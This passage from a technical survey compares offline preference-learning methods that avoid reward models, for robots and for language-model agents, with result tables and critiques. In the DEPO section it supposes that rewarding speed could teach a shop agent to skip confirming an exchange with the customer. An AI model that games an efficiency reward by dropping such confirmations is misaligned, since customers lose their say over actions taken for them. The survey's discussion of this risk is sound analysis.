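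The experiments used two sets of labels. In the dense set, the scripted judge compared every pair of 2,500 clips, about 3.1 million comparisons. In the sparse set, it compared 20,000 clips in 10,000 pairs. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the six tasks. The imitation policy copied all the clips and then only the preferred ones.

| Labels | Policy's input | Imitation | Reward model and IQL | CPL |
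|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Exact positions | 51.3 | 56.2 | 66.6 |
| Dense | Camera images | 53.3 | 61.5 | 64.5 |
| Sparse | Exact positions | 51.4 | 63.1 | 67.9 |
| Sparse | Camera images | 53.9 | 64.9 | 65.4 |

CPL had the highest average in every setting, but its lead over IQL ranged from 10 points to less than one. The two were about level with sparse labels and images, the setting closest to a real robot's. CPL also improved on its training data. Imitating the best 5% or 10% of episodes, chosen by their true reward, gave only 48 to 49% on average. On the button-pressing task, where 16% of the recorded episodes succeeded, CPL reached 30% with sparse labels and exact positions.

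Adding comparisons for the same clips helped CPL on five of the six tasks but sometimes made IQL worse. Hejna and colleagues attribute IQL's decline to its reward model, whose training loss on the door-opening task was near zero with two comparisons per clip but about 0.16 with sixteen. They tuned every method on 10,000 comparisons and kept those settings, so a larger or longer-trained reward model might have narrowed the gap. Comparing every pair of 2,500 clips would take 3.1 million human answers, which is impractical. A complete ranking of the clips would supply the same labels, but even that takes about 25,000 answers.

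Training CPL from images took 10.2 hours on one graphics card and used 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million parameters for IQL. However, CPL's policy has to process whole clips at once, so long clips need a lot of memory. The researchers also used PPO, the online algorithm from language-model training, to train a policy on a learned reward. Even with 3.84 million extra steps in the simulator, PPO didn't consistently beat CPL.

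Two features of these tests probably favor CPL. The judge was designed to follow the regret model, which CPL assumes, although those labels should have helped IQL too, because a reward learned from them is close to the optimal advantage and shows which action is best at every step. The scores are also the highest points on the learning curves, smoothed over 200 test episodes. Hejna and colleagues scored all methods this way, but they note that supervised methods such as CPL overfit easily, so CPL has more to gain from stopping at the right moment. With a real robot, finding that moment would require running the robot throughout training.

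### Results with human labels

Hejna and colleagues used human judgements that Kim and colleagues had released for the walking and hopping robots in D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. The mixed datasets combine expert and mediocre behaviour, while the replay datasets contain what an agent did as it was learning.

| Dataset | Human labels | Reward model and IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
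|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, mixed | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walking, replay | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopping, mixed | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopping, replay | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL could not learn from so few labels alone, so the researchers first trained a network to predict which of two whole clips a person would prefer, then used its predictions to label many more pairs. This network is an extra model whose predictions can be wrong, though it isn't a reward model because it can't score individual actions.

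On the walking replay data, CPL scored 28 points below Preference Transformer. Hejna and colleagues suspect that these labels don't follow the regret model, since one person produced them using rules planned in advance. That may be right, but CPL also trailed Preference Transformer on the hopping replay data and matched or beat it on both mixed datasets. Replay data comes from an agent's early attempts, which contain few good episodes to copy. Preference Transformer uses IQL, which can join the good parts of different episodes, while CPL can't do this because it has no value network.

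The loss works with labels from any source. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback* (2025) prompts a vision-language model with a written task description to compare clips, then trains a policy on the resulting labels using a loss similar to CPL's.

### Other ways to avoid a reward model

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) introduced **DPPO**, the source of CPL's bias and clip-level preference predictor. DPPO scores a clip by how closely the policy's actions match the recorded ones, then trains the policy to match preferred clips better than rejected ones. When CPL uses squared distances, as it did on MetaWorld, the two losses are very similar. The regret model justifies CPL theoretically, but a developer could write much the same training code without it.

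**OPPO**, the method in *Beyond Reward*, describes each trajectory by a list of numbers, $z$. One network compresses a trajectory into its $z$, and a policy learns to reproduce the trajectory from its states and that $z$. The comparisons then determine a target $z^*$, which should be nearer to preferred trajectories than to rejected ones. For distances $d^+$ and $d^-$ from $z^*$ to the two trajectories in a pair, the loss is

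$$\max(d^+-d^-+m,\ 0)$$

where $m$ is a margin. If the distances are 2.0 and 2.5 and the margin is 1, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero once the rejected trajectory is a full unit further away. After training, the policy acts with $z^*$ as its instruction.

On nine walking, running and hopping datasets with scripted labels, OPPO averaged 79.7. Giving the same policy the $z$ of the best recorded trajectory averaged 64.7, so OPPO's target $z$ did more than identify a good episode to copy. A similar network averaged 75.9 when trained on a learned reward and 79.4 when trained on the true reward. These results used up to 50,000 labels. With 500 labels, OPPO's score on the hopping replay data dropped from 88.9 to 68.5.

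OPPO did better still with human labels. It averaged 95.6 on four locomotion datasets and 88.8 on four robot-arm datasets, 12 and 14 points ahead of Preference Transformer with IQL. Much of this lead probably comes from OPPO's policy, a transformer that takes earlier steps as input. OPPO also beat IQL with the true reward, by 11 and 10 points, and better use of the comparisons can't explain that because IQL already had the reward that the comparisons are used to infer.

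**Inverse Preference Learning**, by Hejna and Sadigh, keeps a value function and drops only the reward network. Yang, Hsu and colleagues describe it as training the rewards that a Q-function implies. An action's Q-value is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so subtracting that discounted value gives the reward. If an action has a Q-value of 0.6 and leads to a state worth 0.5, then with $\gamma=0.99$ its implied reward is $0.6-0.495=0.105$. The method trains the Q-function by applying the usual Bradley-Terry loss to sums of these rewards. Kang and Oh (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, also build their method around a value function, because they find that existing algorithms either require too much computation or are unstable in training. Such methods avoid one source of error but still have to learn long-run values.

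### Searching for the task

The method of Yang, Hsu and colleagues, FB-PbRL, does most of its learning before it uses a single comparison. It has three stages:

1. Learn from unlabelled recordings where each action leads. One network gives every state a list of numbers $B$. Another gives every action a list $F$, such that multiplying $F$ and $B$ entry by entry and adding up the results estimates how often the agent will later visit that state.
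2. Train a policy that takes a task vector $z$ as an instruction and chooses the action with the highest $F\cdot z$.
3. Use the comparisons to find the $z$ that people want, and adjust the networks around it.

Suppose the lists had only two entries, one measuring glasses safely racked and the other measuring noise. Lowering a glass might have $F=(0.9,\,0.2)$ and dropping it $F=(0.5,\,0.8)$. Under the task vector $(1,\,-0.5)$, lowering scores 0.8 and dropping scores 0.1. The task vector $(0,\,1)$ rewards only noise, so the robot would drop the glass. The entries in real lists have no such simple meaning, and $F$ also changes with $z$, because what happens later depends on the policy's task.

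To find $z$, the method averages $B$ over each clip and compares the result with $z$ by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\cos(z,\bar B_+)-\cos(z,\bar B_-)\right)$$

If the networks stay fixed, this search involves only a few hundred numbers, and under the method's assumptions it can't get stuck in a false minimum. The difference between two cosines can't exceed 2, so the predicted probability never goes above 0.88. One clear label therefore can't push the vector to an extreme, whereas it can do so to the log-ratios in DPO.

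Yang and colleagues start their derivation from a reward that is a weighted sum of the entries in $B$. The task vector therefore amounts to a small reward model built on features the system has already learned, although they say that this approach removes the need for a reward model.

The experiments tested the method on simulated robots, using recordings of an agent that explored without any task. A scripted judge supplied 2,000 comparisons. The table gives average scores over four tasks per robot, out of a maximum of 1,000. OPRL and LiRE are two-stage methods, and OPRL could also choose which comparisons the judge made.

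| Method | Running robot | Walking robot | Four-legged robot | Point robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPPO | 202 | 242 | 309 | 16 |
| OPPO | 251 | 247 | 569 | 24 |
| OPRL | 276 | 254 | 631 | 337 |
| LiRE | 313 | 232 | 379 | 102 |
| FB-PbRL, search only | 424 | 533 | 663 | 69 |
| FB-PbRL with fine-tuning | 622 | 763 | 847 | 571 |

(Two of the paper's averages for the running robot don't match its task scores, so the figures for OPPO and for search only are recalculated from those scores.)

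The full method performed much better than the others, and cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 reduced its performance by only about 10% in a test on the four-legged robot. It still depended on how well the recordings covered the goal. In a task where the point robot had to reach one of four corners, the full method scored 6 for the bottom-right corner, which rarely appeared in the recordings.

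Learned rewards had already proved a poor way to specify a task for this system, and Yang and colleagues also tested them in fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned the same pretrained system with a Bradley-Terry reward model, it scored 537 on the running robot, 601 on the walking robot and 714 on the four-legged one. Fine-tuning with the vector search was clearly better, with scores of 622, 795 and 847. But the reward-model version still beat all four older methods on all three robots, so most of the improvement came from pretraining on the unlabelled recordings.

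### Making the missing bad examples

A direct method learns what to avoid from rejected clips, but these may be scarce or may leave out important mistakes. Two methods from 2026 therefore generate bad examples.

Qiu et al. (2026), in *Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset*, use recordings labeled only as success or failure. They contrast each successful episode with two altered copies of it. They make one copy by adding random noise to every action, which produces movements outside the recordings. They make the other by replacing actions with those taken in the most similar states from failed episodes. They then train the policy with a loss like CPL's, treating the successful episode as preferred.

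For the kitchen robot, the noisy copies could include grips that nobody recorded, and training would make those grips less likely. Plain CPL can't do this because it has no examples of them. However, nobody has checked the labels, so training would count a slightly different way of lowering a glass as worse than the recorded one, even though it may be just as good. Qiu and colleagues report large improvements over earlier methods in sparse-reward tests.

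PREFINE adapts DPO to safety. Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026), in *PREFINE*, begin with a policy that does its job well but takes risks, and retrain it on 100 safe trajectories and 20 unsafe ones. DPO needs two actions from the same state, and recordings of continuous movement almost never contain that. At each recorded state, PREFINE therefore samples an action from the current policy. In a safe trajectory, the recorded action counts as preferred and the sampled one as rejected. In an unsafe trajectory, the roles are reversed. If $\rho(a)$ is the log-ratio between the current policy and the original one, the losses for one state are

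$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta[\rho(a^+)-\rho(a^-)]\right)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)\quad\text{(safe)}$$

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta[\rho(a^+)-\rho(a^-)]\right)\quad\text{(unsafe)}$$

An extra term, weighted by $\lambda$, trains the policy to imitate safe trajectories. The normaliser cancels, as DPO requires, because both actions are taken from the same state. Training is offline because the policy takes no actions in the environment.

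PREFINE's labels are noisy. A recording in which the robot swings a knife past someone's hand also contains hundreds of harmless movements, and PREFINE treats them all as bad. The researchers counted how often the safety labels of recorded and sampled behaviour contradicted the assumed preference. For a running robot, this happened in about 70% of comparisons early in training and about 62% later. For a walking robot, the figure dropped from 54% to 38%. Taking the second action from the most similar recorded state, where one existed, produced even more contradictions.

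Verma and colleagues tested PREFINE on 12 simulated tasks. The table gives average reward and cost, where a cost below 1 counts as safe. SafeDICE is an earlier method for learning safe behaviour by imitation.

| Method | Seven Safety Gym tasks: reward | Cost | Five Bullet Gym tasks: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.83 | 6.71 | 0.93 | 4.17 |
| Imitating safe trajectories | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
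| SafeDICE | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| PREFINE | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

PREFINE made the policy safe on 11 of the 12 tasks, and took about 1.5 hours to train on a task where SafeDICE took more than 10. The policies lost about a fifth of their reward in Safety Gym and a third in Bullet Gym, though the paper describes their performance as expert-level. Simply imitating the safe trajectories worked about as well in Bullet Gym, so the comparisons seem to have helped only in Safety Gym, where policies trained by imitation stayed unsafe.

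Without the imitation term, the running cost fell even lower, but the policy's task performance collapsed within the first 10,000 training steps. A developer who applies DPO to a robot should probably include such a term from the start. The tests used the simulator's cost measure to determine which trajectories were safe, so they don't establish how well PREFINE would work with human judgements of risk.

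### Choosing between the two routes

The routes differ most in whether the judges or the algorithm must work out the long-run consequences of an action. In the earlier example of the pan laid across the lower rack, it can be enough with a reward model and IQL for judges to dislike the later clips in which the plates don't fit, since IQL can pass that low value back to the moment the pan was placed. CPL learns not to lay the pan there only if the judges foresee the problem and rate that earlier clip lower.

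A reward model also makes more use of unlabelled recordings, because it can score every action in them, while the plain CPL loss uses only the labelled clips. The policy could learn from the other recordings by imitating all of them first, but it would then pick up the old control program's clumsy movements along with the operators' good ones. The other option is to train a preference predictor to label more pairs, which makes CPL somewhat less simple.

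Data quality also seems to affect which approach works better. On the pen-turning task with human labels, where the recordings show skilled behaviour, DPPO scored 76 with human recordings and 75 with mixed ones. In the separate tests of Hindsight Preference Learning, a standard reward model with IQL did far worse on both, and that paper's own method came close to DPPO only on the human recordings. With the point robot, whose recordings show only aimless exploration, the two-stage methods did better, scoring 102 and 337 compared with 16 for DPPO and 24 for OPPO. The implementations differed, and OPRL's choice of questions gave it an advantage, but the gaps are large.

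For 200 labels and recordings of uneven quality, a reward model with IQL is still the better first attempt. CPL becomes more attractive if the makers can remove the old program's episodes and find judges who have steered the arm. Such judges are more likely to recognise a bad decision before its results appear, which CPL relies on.

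## Language-model agents that act over many steps

A language-model agent that searches the web or handles customer requests shares many of the kitchen robot's problems, but its state is only text, so developers can stop a recorded conversation at any point, feed it back to the model and sample a different next action. This lets them compare whole trajectories or single actions from the same state, a choice that robot recordings rarely allow. Whole trajectories are easier to label, but comparing single actions makes it clearer what the model should change and has worked better in most tests so far.

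The labels in these studies all come from task success, an expert's actions or another model's judgements, rather than from people saying which behaviour they prefer. Such labels can make an agent more capable, but they leave out much of what users care about, including whether the agent asks before spending money.

### Two ways to compare

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's agent to exchange a kettle for a larger one. The agent looks up the order, checks the stock and asks the customer to confirm, but then cancels the order instead of exchanging the kettle. Let $a_t$ be the tokens that the model writes at step $t$, including its reasoning and its tool call or message, and let $s_t$ be the transcript up to that point. As before, $\rho(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the log-ratio between the current policy and the reference policy. Trajectory-level DPO adds up these log-ratios over a successful trajectory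 $\tau^+$ and a failed one $\tau^-$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trajectory}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\sum_{t\in\tau^+}\rho(a_t\mid s_t)-\sum_{t\in\tau^-}\rho(a_t\mid s_t)\right]\right)$$

Action-level DPO compares two actions from one state $s$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\rho(a^+\mid s)-\rho(a^-\mid s)\right]\right)$$

Neither loss should include text that comes from the environment, such as search results or the customer's replies. The true probability of that text cancels out, as the kitchen's transition probabilities did. But a language model can also assign probabilities to these tokens, so training will teach it to predict them unless developers exclude them. A 3,000-token web page could easily outweigh the 50-token search that found it.

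Credit assignment, or working out which actions caused the result, is harder with whole trajectories. The trajectory loss gives every action in the failed attempt the same weight, so training pushes down the probability of the correct stock check as hard as that of the mistaken cancellation. If the successful attempt began with identical steps and replies, those steps drop out of the loss, but the steps after the two conversations diverge do not. Over many pairs, stock checks should appear more often in successes than in failures and the noise should average out, but this takes more data. An action-level pair compares cancelling with exchanging at the point of the mistake and leaves out the stock check.

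Whole trajectories also differ in length, and a sum over more tokens can change more. Suppose the model writes 500 tokens in the successful attempt and 2,000 in the failed one. If training makes every token about 1% less likely, the two sums fall from zero to about −5 and −20. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.201, although the model has learned nothing about which action was right. Failed attempts are often longer in practice. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *DEPO* that DeepSeek-V3 took 36 steps on average in a simulated online shop, but fewer than 7 when it succeeded. Dividing each sum by its length removes the effect in this example, but it also makes one disastrous action count for less in a long trajectory.

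Comparing two possible next actions takes less reading than comparing two 40-step transcripts, but a judge has to predict the consequences of each action, as with single robot movements. A search query can look sensible and still fail to advance the task. The developer of a tool-using agent can sometimes avoid this problem by running the task to its end from each action and comparing the results.

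### ETO and DMPO

Two methods from 2024 established the trajectory-level approach. Exploration-Based Trajectory Optimization (ETO) starts with a model trained to imitate expert trajectories. The model attempts the tasks, and ETO then uses the DPO loss to contrast its failures with successful trajectories, using task success as the preference label. Developers can then repeat the cycle with the improved model.

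Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization (DMPO), as Chen and colleagues describe it, changes the loss by normalising for length and constraining how often the policy visits each state-action pair, instead of only its choices within each state. This matters in long tasks, where small errors compound.

### OffSeeker: comparing whole research attempts

Deep research agents answer questions that take many rounds of searching and reading. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, trained one with SFT and DPO alone. They had language models write 66,000 questions about obscure subjects, with clues vague enough that no single search would give the answer. A question took about 11 tool calls on average. Stronger models attempted such questions using the live web. Filtering out wrong answers and broken transcripts left 33,000 trajectories for SFT of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

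The fine-tuned model then attempted each question several times. Another language model scored the attempts for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gave up to four pairs per question, and about 21,000 in all. The preferred attempt is therefore the one that a model judge scored higher, which doesn't guarantee a correct answer. (The paper's formula for the DPO loss covers the whole trajectory and doesn't exclude tool outputs, although the training code may do so.)

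The table compares the results with those of WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size that trained online. GAIA and HLE are broad tests with difficult questions, and the others focus on finding information on the web.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker after SFT | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-zh (Chinese) | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp (English) | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
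| HLE | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO raised all six scores, by 2.2 points on average. Some of the gains were small, such as four more correct answers out of 103 on GAIA and one more out of 100 on XBench-DeepSearch. But versions with 4 and 14 billion parameters also improved on both benchmarks used to test them, so the overall effect is probably real.

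Zhou and colleagues conclude that building a strong research agent doesn't require online reinforcement learning. That's fair if "strong" means competitive with many agents of similar size, but online training may still add a lot. WebExplorer-8B leads on three of the six benchmarks, including BrowseComp-zh by 5 points. In the paper's results table, online training also raised the BrowseComp-zh score of WebSailor-V2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, from 28.3 to 44.1 and its GAIA score from 66.0 to 74.1. These gains are far larger than those OffSeeker got from DPO. On the BrowseComp tests, however, another agent, DeepDive-9B, gained almost nothing from online training. The agents differ in data as well as size, so we can't tell from these results how much OffSeeker would gain.

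The cost argument is stronger, though the paper overstates it. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on live searches, 50 updates cost about $350 in search fees and took 20 to 30 minutes each. They estimate WebExplorer's fees at more than $2,900 and list OffSeeker's as zero, but that zero covers only fees during training. OffSeeker's data came from earlier searches on the live web. At the paper's assumed rate of 15 searches per question and $1 per 1,000 searches, 33,000 SFT trajectories and at least 21,000 attempts for the preference pairs would have cost roughly $800. The main saving is for others, who can train on the published data without repeating the searches.

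### Agentic-DPO: the expert's action against a likely mistake

Expert trajectories show what to do, but they contain few of the mistakes that a weaker model would make. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, get those mistakes from the model itself. After ordinary SFT, their method has four steps:

1. Show the current model the transcript up to an expert action and sample four possible next actions.
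2. Discard any with an invalid format, and any that make the same decision as the expert, such as the same tool call with its arguments in another order.
3. Pair the expert's action with whichever remaining action the model considers most likely.
4. Train on the pairs, then sample new mistakes from the updated model. The main experiments use five rounds.

In the kettle example, the expert exchanges the kettle, and the model's most likely alternative might be to cancel the order. The method is offline in the sense that it never runs the shop environment during training, so nobody has to carry out the cancellation. It is not offline in the sense of learning from a fixed dataset, because it samples the rejected actions from the current model.

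The full loss adds an imitation term, which Chen and Yuille call an SFT anchor:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}},\qquad \lambda=0.5$$

The anchor keeps the expert's action likely, which DPO alone doesn't guarantee. The method also divides $\beta$ by the square root of the longer action's token count, so a pair whose longer action has 100 tokens gets a tenth of the usual $\beta$. This scaling stops pairs of long actions from dominating training, but it doesn't remove length bias within a pair, because both actions get the same factor.

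Training also varies how the actions look. The same decision can appear as a line of text or as structured data, and the tools can have different names. Training sometimes adds an earlier mistake and its correction to the transcript. Both actions in a pair always use the same format, which should make it harder for the model to learn a writing style instead of a decision. In tests with a 2-billion-parameter model on StableToolBench, a tool-use benchmark, removing this variation lowered the score from 90.9 to 88.0 under normal conditions, and from 85.5 to 76.6 when tool names, formats and other details were altered.

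The most relevant test is the retail part of τ-bench, where an agent uses a shop's tools while talking to a simulated customer. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by three sizes of Qwen3.5, averaged over three runs. DFT is a form of SFT that changes how much each token contributes to the training loss.

| Training | 2B | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 14.5 | 16.5 |
| SFT | 18.0 | 20.4 | 21.7 |
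| SFT with varied formats | 22.1 | 26.5 | 23.8 |
| DFT | 25.4 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| ETO | 28.5 | 32.6 | 20.9 |
| GRPO, online | 32.1 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
| Agentic-DPO | 35.2 | 38.5 | 41.4 |

At 9 billion parameters, Agentic-DPO nearly doubled SFT's score and matched online GRPO. Its 1.4-point lead over GRPO is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 3.5 points for Agentic-DPO and 2.5 for GRPO. An Agentic-DPO training step took 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, while a GRPO step took 13.6 times as long. ETO did well on the smaller models, but at 9 billion parameters its average was low and its runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points.

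This is the best evidence so far that offline training can match online training on a task with many steps, but it's less clear how much the comparisons contributed. DFT uses no rejected actions, yet it achieved more than half of Agentic-DPO's gain over SFT. On StableToolBench, removing the anchor cut the 2-billion-parameter model's score to 72.5, below the 83.4 that SFT with varied formats reached without comparisons. In Chen and Yuille's simplified analysis, the strength of the first update is proportional to $\lambda+\beta/2$, so the comparison would account for less than 1% of it at their setting of $\beta=0.008$.

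Part of the benefit may come from imitating the expert only in selected states. The method skips states where the model's samples all agree with the expert, so the anchor concentrates on states where the model goes wrong. The main ablations don't include imitation on those states alone, which would be a useful comparison.

Agentic-DPO also learns only at states from expert trajectories. If the agent cancels the order, it needs to know how to restore it, but trajectories from an expert who never made that mistake don't show how. The invented mistakes in the transcripts help only if they resemble the agent's real ones. Chen and Yuille acknowledge that tasks requiring exploration far beyond the expert data may still need online training. Agentic-DPO raises the Mind2Web score from 45.6 with SFT to 64.4, but that benchmark scores individual steps on recorded websites, so it doesn't test whether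 the agent can recover from its mistakes.

### Checking that an action changes the result

Critical Step Optimization (CSO) uses task success to find the actions that matter. In *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) start from failed attempts by the model they are training. At each step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposes five alternative actions and scores them and the original action from 0 to 1. A step becomes a candidate critical step if the original scores below 0.45 and an alternative scores above 0.65.

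The model under training then continues from the alternative until the task ends. If it gets the right answer, the alternative and the original action form a preference pair. It is important that the model finishes the task itself, because some alternatives might work only for an agent with Claude's skills.

Li and colleagues compared several methods on an 8-billion-parameter agent. The table gives percentages of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

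| Training | What it compares | GAIA | XBench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Nothing | 35.9 | 23.0 |
| ETO | Whole trajectories, by task success | 38.9 | 22.0 |
| Step-wise DPO | Actions at every step, by a model judge | 38.9 | 25.0 |
| IPR | Actions from successful and failed trajectories | 44.6 | 24.0 |
| CSO | Selected actions, by a judge and then task success | 49.5 | 29.0 |

CSO used 671 preference pairs in its main setting. Keeping every pair the judge favoured, without running the tasks to completion, gave 4,126 pairs but a GAIA score of only 43.6. Using task success without the judge's filter gave 1,967 pairs and a score of 48.5. The judge therefore reduced the amount of work, but checking task success did most to improve the labels.

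On the easiest GAIA questions, ETO improved at first but had fallen below the SFT model by its third round of training. Li and colleagues attribute this to a credit-assignment problem, in which ETO penalizes good actions in failed trajectories. CSO reached 61.5 in the second round and stayed there in the third. Collecting data for CSO took about 19% more tokens than for step-wise DPO, but fewer than for ETO.

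One successful continuation is weak evidence that an action was critical. Suppose that from some step the model would succeed 20% of the time whatever it did next. If all five alternatives pass the judge's filter, there is a 67% chance that at least one succeeds by luck, while the original action was tried only once. Running the original action and the successful alternative several times each would give a more reliable label but take more compute.

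### When several actions are right

Agentic-DPO treats any decision that differs from the expert's as a mistake. But a shopping agent could find the right charger by searching for the brand or by filtering on price, and knowing both methods helps if one stops working. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to preserve such alternatives in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*.

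Their method, DDO, returns to a state in the middle of a successful trajectory, where a stronger model proposes different actions and completes the task from each one. Successful actions beat failed ones under the ordinary DPO loss. For two successful actions, the loss instead aims at a fixed ratio between their probabilities. Among the successful actions at a state, the target is

$$q(a)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)^{0.5}$$

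If the reference policy chooses a brand search with probability 0.64 and a price filter with probability 0.16, their ratio is 4 to 1. Taking square roots makes the target ratio 2 to 1, so the brand search remains more likely, but the model uses the price filter more often than before.

The researchers tested a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on BabyAI, a set of navigation tasks, and BabaIsAI, a puzzle game in which the player can change the rules. They also tried pairs from separate attempts at the same task. Most of those pairs came from the first fifth of a trajectory, while pairs from restored states covered the whole task. The table gives success rates.

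| Training | BabyAI | BabaIsAI |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 82% | 90% |
| DPO, separate attempts | 76% | 78% |
| DPO, restored states | 84% | 94% |
| DDO, separate attempts | 87% | 83% |
| DDO, restored states | 92% | 99% |

With the same DPO loss, the model did worse than SFT when trained on pairs from separate attempts and better when trained on pairs from restored states. This supports same-state comparisons more directly than tests that also change the loss. Changing the loss also helped. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, success stayed at 26% with DPO on pairs from restored states and rose to 36% with DDO.

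DPO narrowed the range of successful strategies. Ko and colleagues divided the number of distinct successful strategies by the number of attempts and averaged the result over the three benchmarks. The average was 0.36 after SFT, 0.31 after DPO and 0.40 after DDO. They also replaced one action in successful BabyAI attempts and let the model continue. The DDO model recovered in 75.2% of cases and the DPO model in 69.7%, so the extra variety seems somewhat useful in practice.

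Researchers can restore a state exactly in these benchmarks but often can't in a live service, so developers would need a faithful copy of the service. Without one, they could still use Agentic-DPO's comparisons but couldn't check whether the rejected actions were wrong.

### Preferring shorter trajectories

An agent can also succeed too slowly. Chen and colleagues address this with DEPO, which adapts KTO, a method that learns from unpaired good and bad examples. A good trajectory earned a high reward in fewer than seven steps, while a bad one earned a middling reward and took more than seven. They also made sure that good trajectories had shorter reasoning. The labels therefore reflect both task success and efficiency, and the model is meant to learn from the difference in length.

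DEPO adds a bonus to the log-ratio of each good trajectory:

$$b=\frac{\alpha_1}{\text{average tokens per step}}+\frac{\alpha_2}{\text{number of steps}}$$

With both weights at 3, five steps of 50 tokens each earn a bonus of 0.66. The table shows results on BabyAI, with average tokens and steps per attempt.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: success | Tokens | Steps | Qwen 2.5 7B: success | Tokens | Steps |
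|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 77% | 836 | 13.1 | 47% | 2,062 | 22.5 |
| KTO | 87% | 342 | 10.1 | 58% | 1,199 | 22.8 |
| DEPO | 88% | 327 | 9.3 | 75% | 893 | 16.7 |

For Llama, KTO alone achieved nearly all of the improvement, so the bonus mattered little. DEPO did much better than KTO on Qwen, but this is hard to explain from the formula. The bonus is a constant, so it can only change how strongly each good trajectory influences the update. At the start of training, with the paper's $\beta$ of 0.2, a bonus of 0.66 weakens that influence by about 0.4%, which is a tiny effect in the wrong direction.

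The savings also depend on the task. In WebShop, DEPO reduced token use, but both models took more steps than they did after SFT. Rewarding speed might also teach a shop agent to skip asking the customer to confirm an exchange if the confirmation rarely affects the recorded reward.

### Better messages without better teamwork

Offline training can improve an agent's individual actions without reliably improving the final result. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) studies a game in which three agents, called Directors, tell a fourth, the Builder, how to reproduce a block structure. Each Director sees only one side of the structure.

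GPT-4.1-mini played every role to generate 6,201 preference pairs. In each pair, the preferred message was the one the Builder acted on, and the rejected message came from another Director in the same turn. The Builder had a tool for estimating which moves would help, so its choices carried some information about progress, but they weren't human preferences or proof that a message was right. Over 20 turns, the teams that produced the data increased the correctly completed share of the structure by an average of only 11 percentage points.

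The researchers then trained smaller open models as Directors with SFT, DPO and IPO. GPT-4.1-mini judged how accurately messages from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model described a block, its size and its layer in a sample of ten games. Average accuracy rose from 57% before training to 85% with SFT, 88% with DPO and 96% with IPO, but the teams' results did not improve correspondingly. With a GPT-4.1-mini Builder, DPO helped in some settings, while SFT often made results slightly worse. With the stronger GPT-5.4-mini as Builder, most differences were within the margin of error.

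VanderHoeven and colleagues conclude that offline methods are "not strictly sufficient" for this task. They tested no online method, because of the cost and the difficulty of defining a suitable reward, so the study doesn't show that fresh samples would solve the problem. The problem may lie just as much in the labels. A useful next experiment would be to replace one Director's message, play the game to its end several times, and label as preferred the message that leaves more of the structure correct.

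## Robots and vehicles

A tool-using agent can restart from any point in its transcript, but a robot that has knocked over a glass can't return to the moment before and try a different movement. Robot developers therefore need other ways to obtain comparisons. Most recent work uses vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Preference training has raised these models' success rates, but the largest improvements came from methods that collected new attempts on the robot. Most of the labels reflect whether the robot completed its task, and hardly any record what people prefer.

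### How VLA models produce actions

DPO needs the probability that the policy would produce each action in a pair. Some VLA models provide this directly and others don't. *CrossVLA* (Liu, 2026) compares one model of each kind.

OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, generates each action as seven tokens. Three set how far the gripper moves, three set how it turns, and one opens or closes it. Each token stands for one of 256 equal intervals, so the model generates movements the way a chatbot generates words. The probability of an action is the product of its seven token probabilities, so if each is 0.8, the action has a probability of 0.21. A 300-action episode contains 2,100 tokens, and a trajectory-level loss sums their log-ratios.

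Unlike words, action tokens stand for intervals on a numerical scale, so some wrong tokens are much further off than others. If the gripper can move up to 10 centimetres, each interval is about 0.4 millimetres wide. Choosing the neighbouring interval would hardly matter, while an error of 80 intervals would put the gripper 3 centimetres off. The usual token loss treats both simply as wrong tokens.

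Another model, π0.5, produces continuous actions by flow matching. Like a diffusion model, it starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into a short sequence of actions, called a chunk. It does this in ten small steps, and at each step a network predicts which way and how fast the numbers should move. The exact probability of the chunk depends on how all the steps together stretch or squeeze the space of possible actions, which takes too much computation to work out during training.

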